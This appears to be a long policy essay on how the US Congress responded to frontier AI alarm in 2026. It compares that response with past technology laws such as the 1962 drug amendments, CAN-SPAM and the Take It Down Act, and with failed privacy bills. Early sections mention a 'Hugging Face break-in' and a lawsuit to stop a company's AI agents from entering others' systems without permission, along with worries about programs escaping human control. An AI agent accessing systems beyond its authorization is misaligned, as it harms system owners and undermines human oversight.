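In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. Several other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went public with their fears. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit too, according to Digital Market Reports. These people changed the image of the issue more than they added facts, because they belonged to the group whose expertise had justified leaving the companies alone.

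Polls show broad support for regulation. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac survey in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies. But respondents could favor guardrails without considering AI a priority. The crime study used a much harder test by counting people who named crime as the most important problem, ahead of inflation, health care and everything else. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, has said that AI became a major issue in the midterm campaign, but the Quinnipiac figures don't show how many people based their vote on it.

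The dispute also moved into the courts, which can act without 60 senators or the president's signature, and evidence from lawsuits can become news. On September 29 a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI over the break-in and asked for an order barring the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit meritless. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on October 14, though over harm to chatbot users, including children, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. On November 16 California sued over the break-in itself, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

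The fall in AI shares is the hardest of these shocks to interpret. On November 5 technology stocks had their worst day in a year. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, reported worries about financing and returns, and about whether the Democrats' victory would slow data center construction. So politics was partly a cause of the fall. Lower prices weaken the image of AI as an engine of growth, but they also help opponents of regulation argue that Congress should not burden an industry in trouble.

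### What Congress did

Congress did little about frontier AI in the first weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and members then left for the August recess. On September 9, Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, citing "new, disturbing evidence", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The letter also drew on recent warnings about existential risk, as Kapko (2026) reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. Other senators also sent questions, which ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) connects to growing concern in Washington about programs escaping human control.

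The timing suggests that the warnings, more than the break-in, set off the response, as expected if images matter more than events. The recess could instead explain part of the delay. Activity then rose quickly. Within a week of the warnings, Representatives Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, were founding a caucus on AI and small business that also wanted to start work on a federal framework, Solender reported. By mid-September members had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

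Two senators then tried to pass bills by unanimous consent. On September 16 John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to take up a bill requiring a kill switch in advanced models. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). An objection stopped Mark Warner's safety bill on September 29, and Belmore reported that Warner's office said it came from Ted Cruz.

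*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) had identified the bill that Cruz himself was negotiating as the most likely vehicle for action in 2026. Cruz told Everett and Gold that any markup would now have to wait until after the election. House leaders were no more eager to legislate. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Speaker Mike Johnson, who joined President Trump and AI executives at the White House in late September, promised "steady hands" but no legislation.

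The main hearing took place on September 30 in a Homeland Security subcommittee that Hawley chairs. The subcommittee formally covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Cruz's Commerce Committee is the more obvious place for an AI hearing, so this was a change of venue of the kind Baumgartner and Jones describe. Altman declined an invitation to testify.

Hawley argued for liability, saying "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, asked senators to consider strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, when AI agents cause deaths, injuries or damage to critical infrastructure. Ohm thought existing law might cover the break-in, but only after years of confusing cases.

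The senators disagreed about China, but not along party lines. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, worried that American limits would give China an advantage. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government that censors the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked. This is a dispute over the policy image, and the race with China is still the strongest argument for leaving the companies alone. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, worried that companies may never disclose many incidents. If so, Congress will notice the problem only when a failure is too large to hide.

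Interest continued after the election. On November 19, members of both parties formed a caucus to write AI safety legislation (Wheatley 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). Sanders called AI a national emergency and asked for a pause on advanced systems. But five months after the break-in, Congress had taken only easy steps such as letters, caucuses and hearings, as the friction account predicts.

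### A punctuation or a passing alarm

In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem ordinarily rises and falls. The public discovers the problem with alarm, expects a quick solution, learns what the solution would cost, and gradually loses interest. Something like this has already happened in Congress with AI. ChatGPT's success led the Senate to hold closed forums in 2023, but no frontier safety law followed.

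Solender offers a more hopeful comparison. Crises are now the most common occasion for bipartisan laws, and after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol, Congress passed infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws with votes from both parties. But President Biden supported all three. In the fall of 2026, Congress had what Kingdon would call a recognized problem and several drafts, but the president and the Speaker were opposed and the election was weeks away. The new Democratic majorities will partly open the political window in January, but the president will be the same.

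Attention would rise in much the same way during a punctuation or a passing surge. One sign of a punctuation would be attention that lasts through a few quiet months. That hasn't been tested yet, because a new incident, resignation or lawsuit arrived every few weeks from July to November. Surveys that ask people to name the most important problem would help more than further polls on guardrails. If AI stayed near the top of those lists into the spring of 2027, the comparison with crime in the 1960s would be much stronger.

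Hearings in 2027 will be a poor guide to whether lasting change is coming, because Democratic chairs will hold the ones they have promised whether or not the public is still worried. New bills are also weak evidence, since introducing one takes little effort. Stronger evidence would be a markup in which several Republicans vote for binding duties, a Senate leader giving the resulting bill a week of floor time, or permanent money and staff for a federal testing office. The testing office would matter because crime policy changed permanently through new programs that continued after news coverage faded.

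Opponents' behavior may be the best evidence of whether positive feedback has taken hold, because people who had resisted any law then start competing to write it. Cruz's draft and Paul's study committee might be early signs of this, or ways to delay legislation. A White House text with binding duties would be much harder to explain as an ordinary cycle. If no committee in either chamber has marked up a frontier safety bill by the August 2027 recess, despite Democratic control and the events of 2026, the ordinary cycle will be the better explanation.

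## What past technology statutes show about timing and triggers

Alarm about a new technology has sometimes led Congress to pass a law and sometimes not. The table compares ten statutes with three failed bills, because a list of successes alone would make it seem that every crisis leads to a law. It measures time from the first serious bill, meaning the earliest one that resembled the final law and had sponsors who kept pressing for it. Vote counts are from the last roll call in each chamber, House first, and are omitted for the two radio acts.

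| Law or bill | First serious bill | Time to enactment | Trigger | Votes | Industry | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio Act of 1912 | 1910 | 2 years | Sinking of the Titanic | | Mixed | No state rules to displace |
| Radio Act of 1927 | 1922 | 5 years | Court ruling, then interference between stations | | Wanted it | Federal control of licenses |
| Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | October 1945 | 10 months | Atomic bombings of Japan | 265–79; voice vote | No private industry yet | Federal monopoly |
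| Drug Amendments of 1962 | April 1961 | 18 months | Thalidomide | 347–0; 78–0 | Opposed it, then gave way | Kept, unless in direct conflict |
| Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 | 1971 | Almost 6 years | Contamination by PCBs and Kepone | 360–35; 73–6 | Opposed it, then split | Partly overridden |
| Telecommunications Act of 1996, with Section 230 | 1993 | 2 years | New technology; a 1995 libel ruling | 414–16; 91–5 | Wanted it, fought over terms | Partly overridden |
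| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) | July 1998 | 3 months | Federal survey of websites | 333–95; 65–29 | Accepted it | Inconsistent rules overridden |
| Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 | 1995 | 12 years | No single event | 414–1; 95–0 | Insurers and employers opposed it | Federal floor |
| CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 | 1997 | 6½ years | Flood of spam; a strict California law | 392–5; 97–0 | Wanted it | Federal ceiling, except on deception |
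| Take It Down Act of 2025 | June 2024 | 11 months | AI-made nude images of teenagers | 409–2; unanimous consent | Large platforms backed it | Kept |
| Privacy bill of 2022 | June 2022 | Failed | Spread of state privacy laws | House committee, 53–2 | Split | Ceiling with exceptions |
| Privacy bill of 2024 | April 2024 | Failed | Spread of state privacy laws | No full committee vote | Largely opposed it | Ceiling with exceptions |
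| Kids Online Safety Act | February 2022 | Failed in 2022 and 2024 | Leaked Facebook research | Senate, 91–3 | Split | Floor in the Senate version |

Six of the ten laws took about two years or less, but that count depends on the start date chosen. CAN-SPAM took six and a half years from the first federal spam bill but only eight months from the introduction of the bill that passed. Averaging only the successes also makes Congress look faster than it is, because the average omits failed efforts, which have no end date. For example, the Senate Commerce Committee approved an online privacy bill in 2002, and Congress still had not passed a general privacy law when the 2024 bill failed.

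### With and without a disaster

When the Titanic sank in April 1912, Congress had been considering radio bills since 1910. That August, President William Howard Taft signed an act that required a federal license to transmit but did not clearly let the government refuse one. In April 1926 a court ruled that the Commerce Secretary could not stop the Zenith company from using a frequency assigned to others, and stations began to change frequencies and raise their power as they liked. Broadcasters and listeners both wanted order, and President Calvin Coolidge signed a stronger Radio Act in February 1927, nine days before that Congress expired.

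The Atomic Energy Act passed within a year of Hiroshima because nearly everyone in Washington agreed that the government had to control the technology. They disagreed over whether the military or civilians should be in charge. The War Department backed a bill introduced in October 1945, scientists campaigned against military control, and the act that President Harry Truman signed created a civilian commission.

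Congress took much longer to regulate industrial chemicals. President Richard Nixon's administration proposed controls in 1971, and both chambers passed bills in 1972 and 1973, but they could not agree on how much testing companies should do before selling a new chemical. In 1975 doctors found that the insecticide Kepone had poisoned workers at a plant in Hopewell, Virginia, and the state closed part of the James River to fishing. Worry about PCBs, chemicals used in electrical equipment, was also growing. Congress agreed on a compromise in 1976.

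Two of the laws were not prompted by a disaster. Telephone and cable companies wanted to enter one another's markets, and the 1996 telecommunications law let them. Section 230, the liability shield for online platforms, began as a response to a May 1995 New York ruling against the online service Prodigy. The House adopted it as an amendment that August by 420 votes to 4.

The genetic discrimination law had no such push from industry. Louise Slaughter, a New York Democrat, introduced the first version in 1995, when few Americans had taken a genetic test. The Senate passed versions 95 to 0 in 2003 and 98 to 0 in 2005, and President George W. Bush supported the idea, but Republican House leaders never scheduled a vote. Democrats won the House in 2006 and passed the bill 420 to 3 the next April. Senator Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican, then held it up for about a year.

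COPPA was the quickest to pass. In June 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported that 89 percent of the children's websites it had surveyed collected personal information. Senators introduced a bill in July, online companies accepted it after some changes, and Congress put it in the year-end spending package in October. The 333 to 95 vote was on the whole package.

The Kids Online Safety Act seemed to have similar advantages. Former Facebook employee Frances Haugen had released internal research in 2021 on Instagram's effects on teenagers, and parents whose children had died lobbied for the bill in person. The Senate passed it in July 2024 by 91 votes to 3, and President Joe Biden supported it. But it would have placed a general duty of care on platforms, and critics on the left and right feared that companies would respond by suppressing lawful speech. Speaker Mike Johnson never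 brought it to the House floor.

### The drug law of 1962

American drug law has twice changed after a poisoning, and both times a bill was already pending. Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced the first of these bills in 1933. Four years later a company sold the drug sulfanilamide dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, and 107 people died. Lehnhard (1973), in *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, counts five years of hearings and four major revisions before Congress passed the 1938 law, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

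The 1962 amendments began as a campaign against high drug prices. Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959. Witnesses described enormous markups, and a former company executive said some of the products didn't work. Kefauver's 1961 bill dealt with prices, patents and drug testing. According to an interview with FDA historian John Swann in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, the industry, the American Medical Association, many medical researchers and members of Kefauver's own party opposed it. The White House did not support it early on either. In June 1962 Kefauver complained on the Senate floor that colleagues and administration officials had gutted the bill without his knowledge.

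Meanwhile, Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had been refusing to clear a sedative called thalidomide. Under the 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug if the agency didn't act within 60 days, so Kelsey kept returning the application as incomplete. Late in 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The pediatric cardiologist Helen Taussig saw affected children in Europe and told Congress about them in the spring of 1962. A few newspaper reports followed, and then, Swann says, the story basically ended.

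Kefauver's bill revived because his staff gave Kelsey's story to the Washington Post, which ran it on the front page in July. President John F. Kennedy warned the public about thalidomide at a press conference in August, and the Senate passed the bill unanimously that month. The House approved the final text 347 to 0 on October 4 (Voteview, *Key Vote 87th Congress > House > Vote 226*), and Kennedy signed it six days later.

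The 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments did not closely match the thalidomide disaster. The FDA had never approved thalidomide, so the existing safety rule had worked. The failure was in experimental use, because the manufacturer had given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for trials. The amendments did tighten control of trials and require researchers to obtain patients' consent. But their most important provision, which required companies to prove that a drug worked, had come out of Senator Kefauver's hearings. The amendments also ended the automatic clearance of new drugs after a deadline and gave the FDA power over prescription drug advertising.

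Kefauver did not achieve his main goal of lowering drug prices. *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill*, a newspaper report on the August vote, records the defeat of a provision meant to do this, and *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, notes that Congress removed most of the measures on price competition. Thalidomide gave senators a reason to vote for safety and testing but no reason to confront the industry over prices. In 1962, Time's *Medicine* attributed the law's passage to the thalidomide shock rather than to Kefauver's three-year investigation, though without the investigation Congress would have had no bill to pass in ten weeks.

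By Swann's count, about 17 babies were born in the United States with thalidomide injuries, against 8,000 to 10,000 worldwide. This near miss was enough to prompt legislation, although the harm abroad was visible and easy to understand. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was also a near miss, but it had no victims anywhere whom newspapers could photograph.

### CAN-SPAM and the California deadline

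Senator Frank Murkowski of Alaska introduced the *Unsolicited Commercial Electronic Mail Choice Act of 1997* in May of that year. Senators Conrad Burns, a Montana Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, then worked on the subject for more than four years. The Senate Commerce Committee approved one of their bills in May 2002 but did not file its written report until October, too late for that Congress to pass it. Burns and Wyden introduced another bill on April 10, 2003. By then, spam made up over half of all email, up from about 7 percent in 2001, according to the final act's findings.

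States passed spam laws before Congress did. By counts from the time, about 30 to 37 states had them, and California's was about to become the harshest. Governor Gray Davis signed it on September 23, 2003, and it was to take effect on January 1, 2004. It banned unsolicited commercial email sent to or from the state unless the recipient had agreed to receive it, and it applied to the companies advertised as well as to the senders. The fine was $1,000 per message and up to $1 million per incident, according to CBS News' *California Gets Tough On Spam*, and individuals could sue.

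The Senate passed the federal bill 97 to 0 in October, and the House passed an amended version 392 to 5 in November under suspension of the rules. President Bush signed it on December 16, according to ProPublica's *S.877*. The federal law took effect on January 1, 2004, the day California's law would have taken effect.

The federal law was weaker, allowing companies to email anyone until that person asked them to stop. It banned false headers and misleading subject lines, with up to five years in prison for the worst offenses. The FTC, state attorneys general and internet providers could enforce it. It overrode state laws that specifically regulated commercial email, except for rules against falsity and deception, but did not affect general state laws on fraud, trespass and contracts.

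California's strict anti-spam law probably did not cause the federal law or its override of state rules, but it did create a deadline. The federal bill was already five months old when Governor Davis signed California's law. Consumer Reports' *California Governor Davis Signs Anti-Spam Law* (2003) warned that same day that Congress was considering weaker rules that could block state laws. Mark (2003), in *Bush Likely to Sign Anti-Spam Bill by Jan. 1*, explained that the January 1 date mattered to marketers because California's law would effectively ban newsletters paid for by advertising. The federal bill, which might otherwise have slipped into 2004, passed in time.

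Members who disliked the bill's override of state laws voted for it anyway. John Dingell, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called it regrettable that the bill preempted stronger state laws and did not let citizens sue, but he supported it as a first step, according to the Congressional Record for November 21. Two of the five votes against the bill came from Silicon Valley members Zoe Lofgren and Mike Honda, who preferred California's law (Datamation's *Lawmakers Spam Bill Is a Turkey*). That law was three months old and had not yet taken effect, so no state agency was enforcing it and no residents had come to rely on it. Senators were also under pressure from voters to act quickly. Burns told the Senate that Congress "is always reactive" and that members don't get excited until enough people at home do.

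By contrast, all three state laws on frontier AI will be in force when the next Congress meets.

### The privacy bills of 2022 and 2024

Both privacy bills paired a single national standard, which Republicans and companies wanted, with strong rights, which Democrats wanted. This bargain also looks like the most natural one for AI, but each half lost votes that the other half did not replace.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act 53 to 2 in July 2022. The two opponents, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, were both California Democrats. The bill would have overridden California's privacy law, which voters had strengthened in a 2020 ballot measure that also created a state agency to enforce it. The sponsors exempted a long list of state laws, including Illinois's law on biometric data, but Speaker Nancy Pelosi still kept the bill off the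 floor. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell objected to the weakness of the right to sue that the bill offered in exchange for overriding state laws. Individuals could sue only after a two-year delay, and companies had considerable room to force disputes into private arbitration.

In April 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Washington Republican who chaired the House committee, released a new draft. It let people sue sooner and limited forced arbitration, but still preempted most state privacy laws. Its sponsors chaired both committees, which removed two obstacles that had mattered in 2022. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on Senate Commerce, opposed letting people sue, and California officials again opposed preemption. In June the sponsors dropped civil rights protections to win over Republicans, and many civil rights and privacy groups withdrew their support. House Republican leaders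 still objected, and McMorris Rodgers cancelled the committee vote shortly before it was due to begin.

The spread of state privacy laws made a federal deal harder, although it should have helped by raising the cost of having no federal rule. Between the summers of 2022 and 2024, the number of states with comprehensive privacy laws rose from five to about eighteen. Most of the new laws resembled one another, were easier on business than California's, and gave consumers no general right to sue. A company could comply with all of them at tolerable cost, and a federal law that allowed private lawsuits might have cost it more. In the terms of the spatial model, the status quo had moved to a position that industry could accept, so fewer federal bills could beat it.

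Something similar may be happening with frontier AI. The three state laws are alike in most respects, and a developer that meets the strictest version of each duty will comply with all three. If other states copy these laws, companies may feel little need to accept a strong federal duty in exchange for preemption. A state law that included a release ban or let victims sue would quickly make that trade more attractive.

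### The Take It Down Act

Elliston Berry, a Texas student, was 14 when a classmate used AI to make fake nude pictures of her and shared them on Snapchat. Senator Ted Cruz met Berry's family and said the pictures came down only after a senator's office called the company. In June 2024 Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act, which proposed criminal penalties for publishing such images and a 48-hour deadline for platforms to remove them once notified.

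The Senate passed the Take It Down Act by unanimous consent in December 2024, and negotiators put it into a year-end spending package. The package fell apart when Elon Musk and President-elect Trump attacked it, and a shorter replacement left the bill out. The sponsors started again in January 2025, and the Senate approved the bill in February without a recorded vote. IAPP's *Take It Down Act the next bipartisan US federal privacy AI law* listed First Lady Melania Trump's campaign for the bill among the reasons to expect a quick signature. The House voted 409 to 2 for it on April 28, and Trump signed it on May 19, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signed S. 146 into Law* (2025).

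Privacy Daily's *House Passes Take It Down Act on Near-Unanimous Vote Despite Privacy Concerns* (2025) reports objections to the bill from encryption advocates. Others feared that the deadline would lead platforms to delete lawful material without checking. These groups could not easily ask members to vote against the bill while teenage victims were in the gallery.

Several choices kept the opposition small. Most states already had laws against sharing intimate images without consent, so the crime was familiar, and the bill left those laws in place. It had the FTC enforce the removal duty and gave victims no new right to sue the platforms. Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok endorsed the bill. A related bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would have let the same victims sue the people who made or shared such images. The Senate passed it without objection in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before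 that Congress ended. The lawsuits were an added complication for House leaders.

The Kids Online Safety Act also had sympathetic families, a president in favor and 91 votes in the Senate. It differed mainly in breadth. A platform can tell what it must do when someone reports a fake nude image, but a duty to prevent harm to minors affects how the whole product works. Every company and civil liberties group has something to fear from such a duty. A frontier AI law would be closer to the Kids Online Safety Act in breadth, unless it were limited to a few specific acts, such as filing an incident report.

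### When Congress has overridden the states

State law played a part in most of these cases. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reviewed a century of decisions on technologies from aircraft to genetically modified food and found three main purposes behind federal overrides of state law. Congress wanted to stop conflicting rules from dividing a national industry, to keep one unusual state from setting policy for everyone, or to use expertise that only the federal government had.

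Carmakers and food manufacturers both sought federal rules to avoid having to follow many different state ones. California limited car emissions in the early 1960s, and carmakers argued that it was a special case and other states didn't need to follow. When New York and Pennsylvania began to consider their own rules, the companies started asking for a national standard. Congress authorized federal rules in 1965 and overrode state ones in 1967, letting only California seek a waiver. Carmakers could accept two standards but not many. Around 1990, food manufacturers lobbied for preemption of state labeling rules and got it, along with strict federal rules that states could enforce but not change.

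Vermont's 2014 law requiring labels on genetically modified food is the clearest case of an outlier. Less than a month after it took effect in 2016, President Barack Obama signed a much weaker federal standard that replaced it. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that food companies were worried about more than Vermont, since about half the states had similar proposals pending. Most experts thought the foods posed no extra risk, which made Vermont's rule hard to defend on its merits.

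They conclude that the best time for a federal law is after state rules have begun to conflict but before they are entrenched, because people who want regulation can then make a deal with companies that fear many state rules more than one federal rule. They also find that Congress seldom preempts a whole policy area and usually replaces the state rules it removes with a federal rule. The Brennan Center's *Congress Shouldn't Stop States from Regulating AI* (2025) makes the same point about broadcasting, aviation, copyright, product labels and medical devices to argue against the 2025 moratorium.

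Congress can pass a moratorium on state law without setting a federal rule in its place, at least when the moratorium protects consumers from a tax that few states are collecting yet. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred new state taxes on internet access for three years and imposed no federal tax instead. It passed in the same spending package as COPPA, and Congress kept renewing it until it made the ban permanent in 2016.

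The study also raises a legal doubt, citing the Supreme Court's ruling in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that Congress may not forbid states to legislate unless it also regulates private conduct. This doubt may not be hard to overcome. In the same case, the Court treated the 1978 airline law as valid because it gave airlines a federal right to set their own prices and routes. Congress could try to write an AI moratorium as a similar right for developers.

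In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins applied these lessons to AI and found no patchwork of state laws that needed fixing. Most state laws dealt with particular uses of AI. Only Colorado had placed sweeping duties on developers, and its governor had reservations. They thought the case for federal rules was strongest for the development of large models, because that business is national, has high fixed costs, and poses risks that call for federal expertise. They considered transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection sensible places to start.

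They also warned industry that a single national regulator could become a bottleneck, as critics say of the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

They worried then about New York's proposed ban on dangerous releases, which the state dropped three months later. Three states have since enacted frontier laws, so the window for federal legislation that the study describes may now be open, although these laws conflict much less than carmakers feared state laws would in the 1960s. The study's weakness is that it draws its lessons mainly from cases in which Congress acted. Congress did not act on privacy, despite diverging state laws, a national market and industry lobbying for uniformity. The window for privacy legislation may have closed when California's voters created their own privacy agency, or there may never have been a bill that both sides preferred to the state laws.

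### What the passed laws have in common

Most of the ten laws followed an identifiable shock, but so did the failed bills. The privacy bills followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, and the children's safety bills followed the release of Haugen's documents. The telecommunications and genetic discrimination laws passed without a shock. Large majorities don't distinguish the laws from the failed bills either, since the failed Kids Online Safety Act won a larger share of the Senate than the chemicals or children's privacy laws did. Leaders mostly bring up bills that will pass easily, so a lopsided vote is a poor sign of how hard the earlier stages were.

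In all ten cases the president was willing to sign, as nearly any law requires, but this doesn't explain how the president became willing. Kennedy's White House, for example, moved only after thalidomide. Divided government alone was not much of an obstacle. Half of the laws passed under it, and in 1976, 1996, 1998 and 2008 the president faced a Congress controlled entirely by the other party, as Trump will from January 2027. But Gerald Ford, Bill Clinton and George W. Bush did not regard those bills as attacks on an industry they had promised to protect.

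Industry wanted or accepted most of the laws. It opposed the 1962 drug law and, at first, the chemicals law, but both passed after people were visibly hurt. Insurers and employers opposed the genetic discrimination law, which took 12 years and a change of House majority to pass.

Opposition from House leaders most clearly distinguishes the failed bills. Pelosi stopped the 2022 privacy bill, Republican leaders stopped the 2024 one, and Johnson stopped the Kids Online Safety Act. House leaders also blocked the genetic discrimination bill until the majority changed. This is the best historical reason to expect that the new House will matter for AI. One complication is that the next Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, represents New York, and the FRONTIER Act would displace that state's frontier law much as the 2022 bill would have displaced California's privacy law.

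Whether a bill lets ordinary users sue is a fairly good guide to which internet bills passed. COPPA, CAN-SPAM and the Take It Down Act don't let them sue, while both failed privacy bills would have. Leaving out private lawsuits doesn't guarantee passage, since the Kids Online Safety Act left enforcement to officials and also failed. The FRONTIER Act more closely resembles the laws that passed because it relies on the Commerce Department and attorneys general. Senator Josh Hawley's plan to make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents would face the opposition that defeated the privacy bills, as would the strict liability that Paul Ohm raised at Hawley's September hearing.

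### How far thirteen cases can be trusted

Even a trait that all ten laws share could be missing from many future ones. If only 74 percent of such laws had the trait, all ten laws in a random sample would still have it about 5 percent of the time. The uncertainty is much greater for traits that seven or eight of the laws share.

The sample is also unrepresentative. It consists of laws that people remember and three bills that failed despite strong support. Two had the backing of a chamber or a committee, and the third had the backing of both committee chairs. Most bills stop much earlier and leave little history. The comparison can therefore help explain why some bills pass and others only come close, but it offers little evidence about how bills get that far.

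Triggers look more powerful in hindsight than they are, because something alarming happens in almost every field every few years and a historian can nearly always find an event shortly before a law. A better test is to start with the events and see whether laws followed. In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax. The next year Congress made it free to freeze a credit file, but it never passed a general law on data breaches. When the thalidomide news broke, there was an unusual combination of a finished bill, a senator with staff ready to use the news, and an election three months away. Three of the ten laws, those of 1962, 1976 and 1998, were enacted in October of an election year, when members wanted something to show voters and the session was about to end.

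The duties in a frontier AI law are mostly aimed at disasters that haven't happened. The genetic discrimination law was similarly aimed at a practice that was still rare, and it took the longest of the ten laws to pass. The atomic law also addressed future danger and was among the fastest, but the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already shown what the technology could do. A large AI accident could lead Congress to act as quickly as it did in 1946, or to pass a narrow law about that one kind of accident.

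The targets also differ. Spammers and people who post fake nude images had almost no lobbyists. Frontier developers are among the most valuable companies in the country, have some executives who are close to the president, and can argue that rules will help China. But some of their own employees are asking for regulation, and drug and chemical companies faced far less of this pressure in 1962 and 1976.

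The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 suggest that after a disaster, Congress will take up an existing bill and keep the parts that the disaster seems to justify. If that bill is the FRONTIER Act, its audits and emergency orders would look justified after an AI accident. Its ban on state rules would be unrelated to the accident, much as Kefauver's price controls were unrelated to the drug disaster. But AI companies would support the ban, whereas drug companies opposed the price controls.

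## What makes a statute last

Congress can change a law only by getting a new bill past the veto points that obstructed the original, so those veto points protect a law once it is enacted. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Congress has enacted a law at 5 on the strictness scale from the earlier worked example, where 0 means no safety duties and 10 means federal licensing. An election then brings in a president at 1, a House median at 2 and a Senate median at 2.5, all of whom want a much weaker law. A bill to loosen the rules still needs 60 senators. If the 60th senator, counting from the most lenient, is at 4.5, that senator will accept nothing below 4, so the new majority can move the law only from 5 to 4. Without the filibuster, it could bring the law down to about 2.

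Veto points protect a law only if it stays in force when Congress does nothing. Repeal and amendment both require a bill, which opponents can block at any veto point. But a law with an expiry date ends unless Congress passes a bill to renew it, so its opponents can end it by blocking renewal at a single veto point. Enforcement also depends on Congress providing money every year and on the president being willing to use the law.

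Veto points also affect what legislators try to pass. Stephenson (2013), in *Does Separation of Powers Promote Stability and Moderation?*, modeled a party that wants a statute that would burden its rival. The party can soften the bill to give its rival less reason to repeal it later, but it has less reason to compromise if veto points make repeal unlikely. A system with many veto points may therefore have long periods with little legislation and occasional bursts of one-sided statutes. The 60-vote rule limits these bursts in the United States, because one party rarely holds 60 Senate seats. Democrats briefly did in 2009, and that December they passed the Affordable Care Act through the Senate without a Republican vote.

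The Affordable Care Act shows how much a surviving law can lose. Scheffler (2024) counts more than 70 attempts in Congress to repeal it and more than 2,000 legal challenges in its first decade. The act survived, but Congress repealed its long-term care insurance program, its board for controlling Medicare costs and three of the taxes meant to pay for it. The Supreme Court made its expansion of Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, optional for states. Scheffler traces many of these losses to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which the choices that help a bill pass leave the law more vulnerable afterward.

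### How often Congress undoes its laws

Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, found 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 per two-year Congress. They used survival analysis to estimate how long laws last before repeal. Repeal became more likely as Congress moved left or right after enactment, and less likely when the House and Senate were far apart ideologically. Party mattered more than either factor. Repeals were most common when the majority party voted together and had recently returned to power after a long time in the minority.

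LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* measures a party's time out of power by the number of chambers it failed to control over the previous ten years, counting each chamber once per Congress. Republicans scored 9 out of 10 when they took over in 1995. For that majority, the paper reports, a one-standard-deviation rise in party unity would have raised the probability of repeal by 208 percent, which would turn a 2 percent chance into one of about 6 percent. If Republicans won back both chambers in 2028, they would score 6 on the same count. They would have a smaller backlog of laws to undo than in 1995, though a unified party might still target an AI law it disliked.

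Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* summarizes later work by the same two political scientists, which covered every bill introduced over 60 years. Repeals were less likely to become law than reauthorizations, amendments, spending bills or bills creating new laws. Supporters of a new law can write it in many ways and trade votes over its contents, whereas a repeal only restores the old policy. Repeal is most likely in the ten years after enactment, and its probability then drops sharply as companies and voters come to depend on the law. Older laws are still sometimes repealed. Ragusa gives three landmark examples from the 1990s, when Congress repealed laws between 21 and 66 years old that had separated commercial from investment banking, set the national speed limit and created the main federal cash welfare program.

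Ragusa predicted early in 2025 that Republicans would struggle to repeal two Biden-era programs, the CHIPS Act's subsidies for chip factories and the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy credits, because companies in Republican districts benefited from both. The prediction was half right, because that July Republicans used budget reconciliation to end many of the energy credits early but raised the tax credit for chip factories. An AI safety requirement would be harder to repeal through reconciliation than a tax credit, but fewer companies would defend it.

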